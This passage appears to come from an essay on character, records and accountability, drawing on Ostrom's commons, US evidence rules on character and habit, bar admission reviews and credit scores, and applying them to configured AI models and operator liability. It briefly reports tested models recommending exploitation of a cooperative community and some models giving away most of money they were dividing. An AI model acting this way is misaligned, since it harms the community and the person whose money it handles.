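The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied institutions that assume people are neither fully trustworthy nor knaves. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described communities that had shared pastures, forests or irrigation water for generations without ruining them. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let each family graze only as many cows on the common meadow in summer as it could feed through the winter. The official who caught violators kept half the fine. In Spanish irrigation systems, a farmer waiting for water stood close to the one whose turn was ending, so each had a reason to watch the other.

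Ostrom argued that many people in such communities are conditional cooperators, who keep the rules as long as most others do. Monitoring then catches cheats and reassures everyone else that they aren't being exploited. In a hypothetical village of 100 farmers, 10 always keep the rules, 10 never do, and 80 keep them if they believe that at least 70 others do. With accurate information, 90 farmers keep the rules. If the farmers believed a false rumour that only 60 did, the number would fall to 10, although nobody's character had changed.

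Devesh Rustagi, Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld (2010) tested this idea with 49 groups that managed forests in Ethiopia. They used an economic game to identify conditional cooperators. Groups with more conditional cooperators had healthier forests, and conditional cooperators spent more time patrolling. The researchers didn't assign people to groups, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the result. Still, the study links a disposition measured in a game to conduct outside it.

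The small fines in Ostrom's communities don't seem to have backfired as the day-care fine did. The users had often made the rules themselves, penalties rose for repeat offenders, and a farmer had to keep living beside the people he had cheated. We can answer three of the four questions from these conditions. The commons needed people who were fairly widely willing to cooperate, who responded to incentives, and who stayed long enough to remember who had cheated, but it didn't need people of exceptional virtue.

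A configured model doesn't meet these conditions by default. It can respond to what others have done only if the prompt or a stored log contains that information. Even then, the models that Klingborg and colleagues tested tended to recommend exploiting a cooperative community unless the user said he cared about conforming. An operator could write that concern into the system prompt, but the other users of the commons would then have to trust the operator to leave it there.

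### Courts that distrust character

In American federal courts, Rule 404 in the United States Code's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2023) bars evidence of a person's character when it is offered to show that the person acted in line with that character on a particular occasion. If a cashier is on trial for stealing from the till, the prosecutor ordinarily can't introduce evidence that she is dishonest, or that she stole from an earlier employer, to suggest that she probably stole this time too.

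The exceptions are extensive:

- A defendant in a criminal case may offer evidence of a relevant good trait, and the prosecutor may then answer it.
- The defendant may also offer evidence of the alleged victim's character, within limits in sexual cases. The prosecutor may answer that too, and may show that the defendant has the same trait. In a homicide case, the prosecutor may show that the victim was peaceful to answer a claim that the victim attacked first.
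- Lawyers may challenge or support a witness's truthfulness, in some cases with past convictions.
- Evidence of other acts may come in for a different purpose, such as proving motive, intent, a plan, identity or the absence of a mistake.
- Where someone stands accused of sexual assault or child molestation, the court may admit evidence that the person committed other such offences. Congress added this exception in 1994.

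The rule resembles situationism, but its drafters had other reasons for it too. They quoted a California commission that called character evidence "of slight probative value", which fits the correlation of about 0.20 between different tests of children's honesty. The commission also worried that jurors would punish a bad man for his character, whatever he had done this time. The drafters conceded that the pattern of exceptions owes more to history than to logic. For example, only the defendant may raise the subject of his character first, though good character presumably predicts conduct no better than bad character does.

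In practice, courts admit character evidence more often than the rule suggests. *Character Assassination*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, quotes the rule's advisory committee, which observed in 1991 that the provision on other acts had become one of the most cited rules of evidence and that prosecutors accounted for nearly all of its use. Bavli (2024), in *Correcting Federal Rule of Evidence 404*, proposes amending the rule so that courts exclude evidence whose relevance actually depends on character. The Supreme Court (2026) amended a different rule in April but did not change this one.

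Rule 406, by contrast, admits evidence of habit. The drafters' notes in the United States Code distinguish a careful person, who tends to act prudently in business, at home and on the road, from someone who always gives a hand signal before turning left. A habit is a regular response to a specific, recurring situation, and the notes describe it as far more uniform than conduct that merely reflects character. This is close to Doris's distinction between global and local traits. Lawyers drew it well before him, and the courts, like Doris, favored the narrower kind of disposition.

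Courts apply a strict standard for what counts as a habit. They have generally refused to treat heavy drinking as a habit when a party offered it to prove that someone was drunk at the time of an accident. In 1964 a court excluded a defendant's evidence that he usually observed the Sabbath, which he had offered to show that he was at home rather than committing larceny. The judges doubted that such a voluntary practice was regular enough to count as a habit.

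A configured model can meet this standard better than most people. If it refused a refund in 990 of 1,000 nearly identical logged cases, that is strong evidence of what it did in the next one. Rule 406 covers the routine practice of organisations as well as the habits of persons. Routine practice may be the more natural category for a model that a company runs, though the rule doesn't mention models. An investigator can also run the same case again if the company has kept the exact prompt and model version.

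The logs are much weaker evidence of a general trait. A model's refusals to give refunds don't show that it would be strict about loans, and a change of layout could lead it to treat even the next refund request differently. The caution that leads courts to exclude evidence of a cashier's old theft applies here too.

### Institutions that trust the past

People who want to practise law in the United States usually have to pass a character review as well as an examination. Reviewers look at matters such as criminal convictions, debts and academic misconduct. The review works only if past conduct predicts how applicants will behave in a job they haven't yet held, with temptations that students rarely face, such as control of a client's money.

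Leslie Levin, Christine Zozula and Peter Siegelman compared the application files of lawyers admitted in Connecticut around 1990 with their later disciplinary records. Some items in the files were associated with a higher risk of discipline, but they were of little use for predicting which lawyers would be disciplined, partly because discipline is rare. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 applicants, 30 later face discipline. If a warning sign appears in the files of 30 percent of those 30 and 10 percent of the rest, it flags 106 people, of whom only 9 will face discipline. Rejecting everyone with the sign would exclude 97 people who would not have faced discipline and still admit 21 of the 30 who would.

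The study could follow only applicants the reviewers had admitted, so the worst applicants may be missing from it, and only some misconduct leads to discipline. The review may therefore be more useful than it looks, but these gaps aren't evidence that it is.

Credit records do better at their original task, predicting whether borrowers will repay. In a 2007 report to Congress, the Federal Reserve found that credit scores predicted which borrowers would fall behind on payments, both in the whole population and in each major demographic group. Lenders use past repayments to predict future ones, so the two situations are much alike. A borrower's income and expenses also tend to carry over, so a score can be accurate without measuring character.

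Some employers check applicants' credit records, as lenders do, to judge whether they are trustworthy. Jeremy Bernerth and his colleagues (2012) compared employees' credit scores with ratings of their work. People with higher scores tended to do their jobs better, but the scores weren't reliably related to misconduct at work. A record that is useful for deciding on loans may not help predict theft by employees.

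Records also become less informative with age. American courts restrict the use of a witness's convictions once they are more than ten years old. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026) discusses a proposal to end the ten-year count on the day the trial begins.

### How much a record is worth

The intraclass correlation gives a rough idea of what to expect from a record. An illustrative value of 0.27 lies within the range of 0.18 to 0.33 that psychologists found for people's momentary behaviour. If a person's situations keep the same mix, the averaging formula implies that the average of ten past acts correlates at 0.79 with the average of the next ten:

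10 × 0.27 / (1 + 9 × 0.27) = 2.7 / 3.43 = 0.79

The correlation with the next single act is lower, because averaging removes noise from the record but not from the new act:

0.27 × √10 / √(1 + 9 × 0.27) = 0.854 / 1.852 = 0.46

If the acts follow bell curves, the person with the better record of two will do better over the next ten acts about 79 percent of the time, but on the next single act only about 65 percent of the time. References are therefore more reliable for an employer who cares about a year of ordinary work than for one who is about to leave somebody alone with the safe. With an intraclass correlation at either end of the range, the correlation between the record and a single act would be 0.35 or 0.52, and the correlation between the record and ten acts would be 0.69 or 0.83.

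The same calculation applies to a collection of configured models, but the lasting differences between them come partly from their weights and partly from their system prompts. If an operator rewrites the prompt after the tenth act, only the part from the weights carries over. The table covers the case where the new prompt is unrelated to the old one.

| Share of the lasting difference that survives the new prompt | Correlation with the next act | Correlation with the average of the next ten |
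|---|---|---|
| All of it, because the prompt didn't change | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| Half | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| A tenth | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

We don't know what share survives in real models, but it is probably larger for some refusals than for generosity. A person's record also loses some of its value when she changes employers, because her new manager and customers may bring out different conduct. But the new employer can't change her upbringing.

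When nobody changes the prompt, a model's record can be better evidence than any person's because it can be much longer. After ten fair decisions in a row, we can be 95 percent confident that the model with that prompt is unfair no more than 26 percent of the time. After 1,000 fair decisions in a row, the limit falls to 0.3 percent. These limits assume that the decisions are independent and that future cases resemble past ones, so the record is weak evidence of how the model will respond to a phrase that no customer has used yet.

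A model's record should therefore belong to the combination of weights and system prompt that produced it, and should end when either changes. Tying the record to a product name isn't enough, because a product can keep its name and good reviews after its instructions change completely, whereas a lawyer's disciplinary history follows the same person from one firm to another.

### Someone who can be held to account

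Contract law requires little of a person's mental state. Holmes argued that a contract depends on two parties "having said the same thing" rather than having meant the same thing, and that the duty to keep a contract is only a prediction that whoever breaks it must pay damages. A model can produce the required words. But whoever owes damages must still exist when the court gives judgment and have assets to pay them with, and a configured model has no bank account and may not last until the trial.

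Companies already posed a similar problem, because no one can imprison a company. The law treats a company as a lasting holder of property, so its creditors can sue it even after every employee has left. The simplest arrangement for a model is likewise to hold its operator or developer responsible for what it does. The law would then not need to treat the model as a person, just as it doesn't treat a company's delivery van as one.

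The notes to the evidence rules mention a kind of lawsuit that fits this arrangement. Someone who lends a car to an incompetent driver may be liable for negligently entrusting it to him. The court then has to decide whether the driver was competent, so the ban on character evidence doesn't apply, and the injured person may prove specific earlier incidents. An operator that deployed a model after seeing it treat customers erratically would be in a position comparable to the lender's, whether or not courts extend the doctrine to such operators.

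Making the operator pay doesn't replace everything that accountability does for people. Disbarring a lawyer is partly meant to stop that person from doing further harm. Withdrawing one configured model achieves this only if the operator doesn't bring back the same weights with a slightly different prompt. Punishment also works partly because others hear of it and feel afraid, and the evidence doesn't show that models react this way.

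### What people expect of a model that acts for them

Someone who asks a model to divide money for her is using an old institution, in which an agent acts on another person's behalf. The agent owes loyalty to that person and some fairness to everyone else, and these duties can conflict. Niszczota and Antoniou measured what 2,658 participants in Britain and the United States considered appropriate for such an agent.

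In the British experiment, raters approved most of an equal split of £10, whether a human dictator or a model acting for one chose it. But they judged eight of the eleven possible splits less appropriate when the model chose them, including every split that left the dictator with more than the recipient. The largest gap, when the model gave away £4, was 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, about a third of the distance between neighbouring answers such as "somewhat" and "very" appropriate.

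The rating for an equal split fell by almost as much, 0.20, when a model made it. An equal split isn't stingy, so some of the disapproval may be about leaving the decision to a machine at all. That can't be the whole explanation, because ratings for models and people hardly differed when the recipient got £8 or £9. When the dictator was a model, nearly twice as many raters gave their highest rating to handing over the whole £10 as when it was a person.

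The American experiment used the ultimatum game, where the recipient can reject an offer. Participants found it no more appropriate to reject a low offer from a model than from a person. But when the offer was more than half, they found it more appropriate to reject a model's offer than a person's, by 0.12 to 0.17. When a model decided whether to reject an offer, they judged it much as they would a person. Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people don't want a model to be mean to strangers or too generous with the money of the person it represents, but don't mind it enforcing fairness.

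Most models in *Benevolent Dictators* chose equal splits, which would satisfy the first of these expectations. Three of the models often gave most of the money away, which looks kind in a game but could be a breach of duty if the money belonged to a client.

These are judgments about what is appropriate, and people may act differently when their own money is involved. Niszczota and Antoniou cite an experiment by Borthakur and colleagues in which players of a repeated game were less likely to reject generous offers from an AI than from a person. Participants in the judgment experiments also rated the splits one at a time. They never rated a model whose splits changed with the format of the request, such as one that gave half to one stranger and nothing to the next because the second request was a bulleted list. The experiments therefore don't show how much inconsistency people would accept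 from a model whose splits are fair on average.
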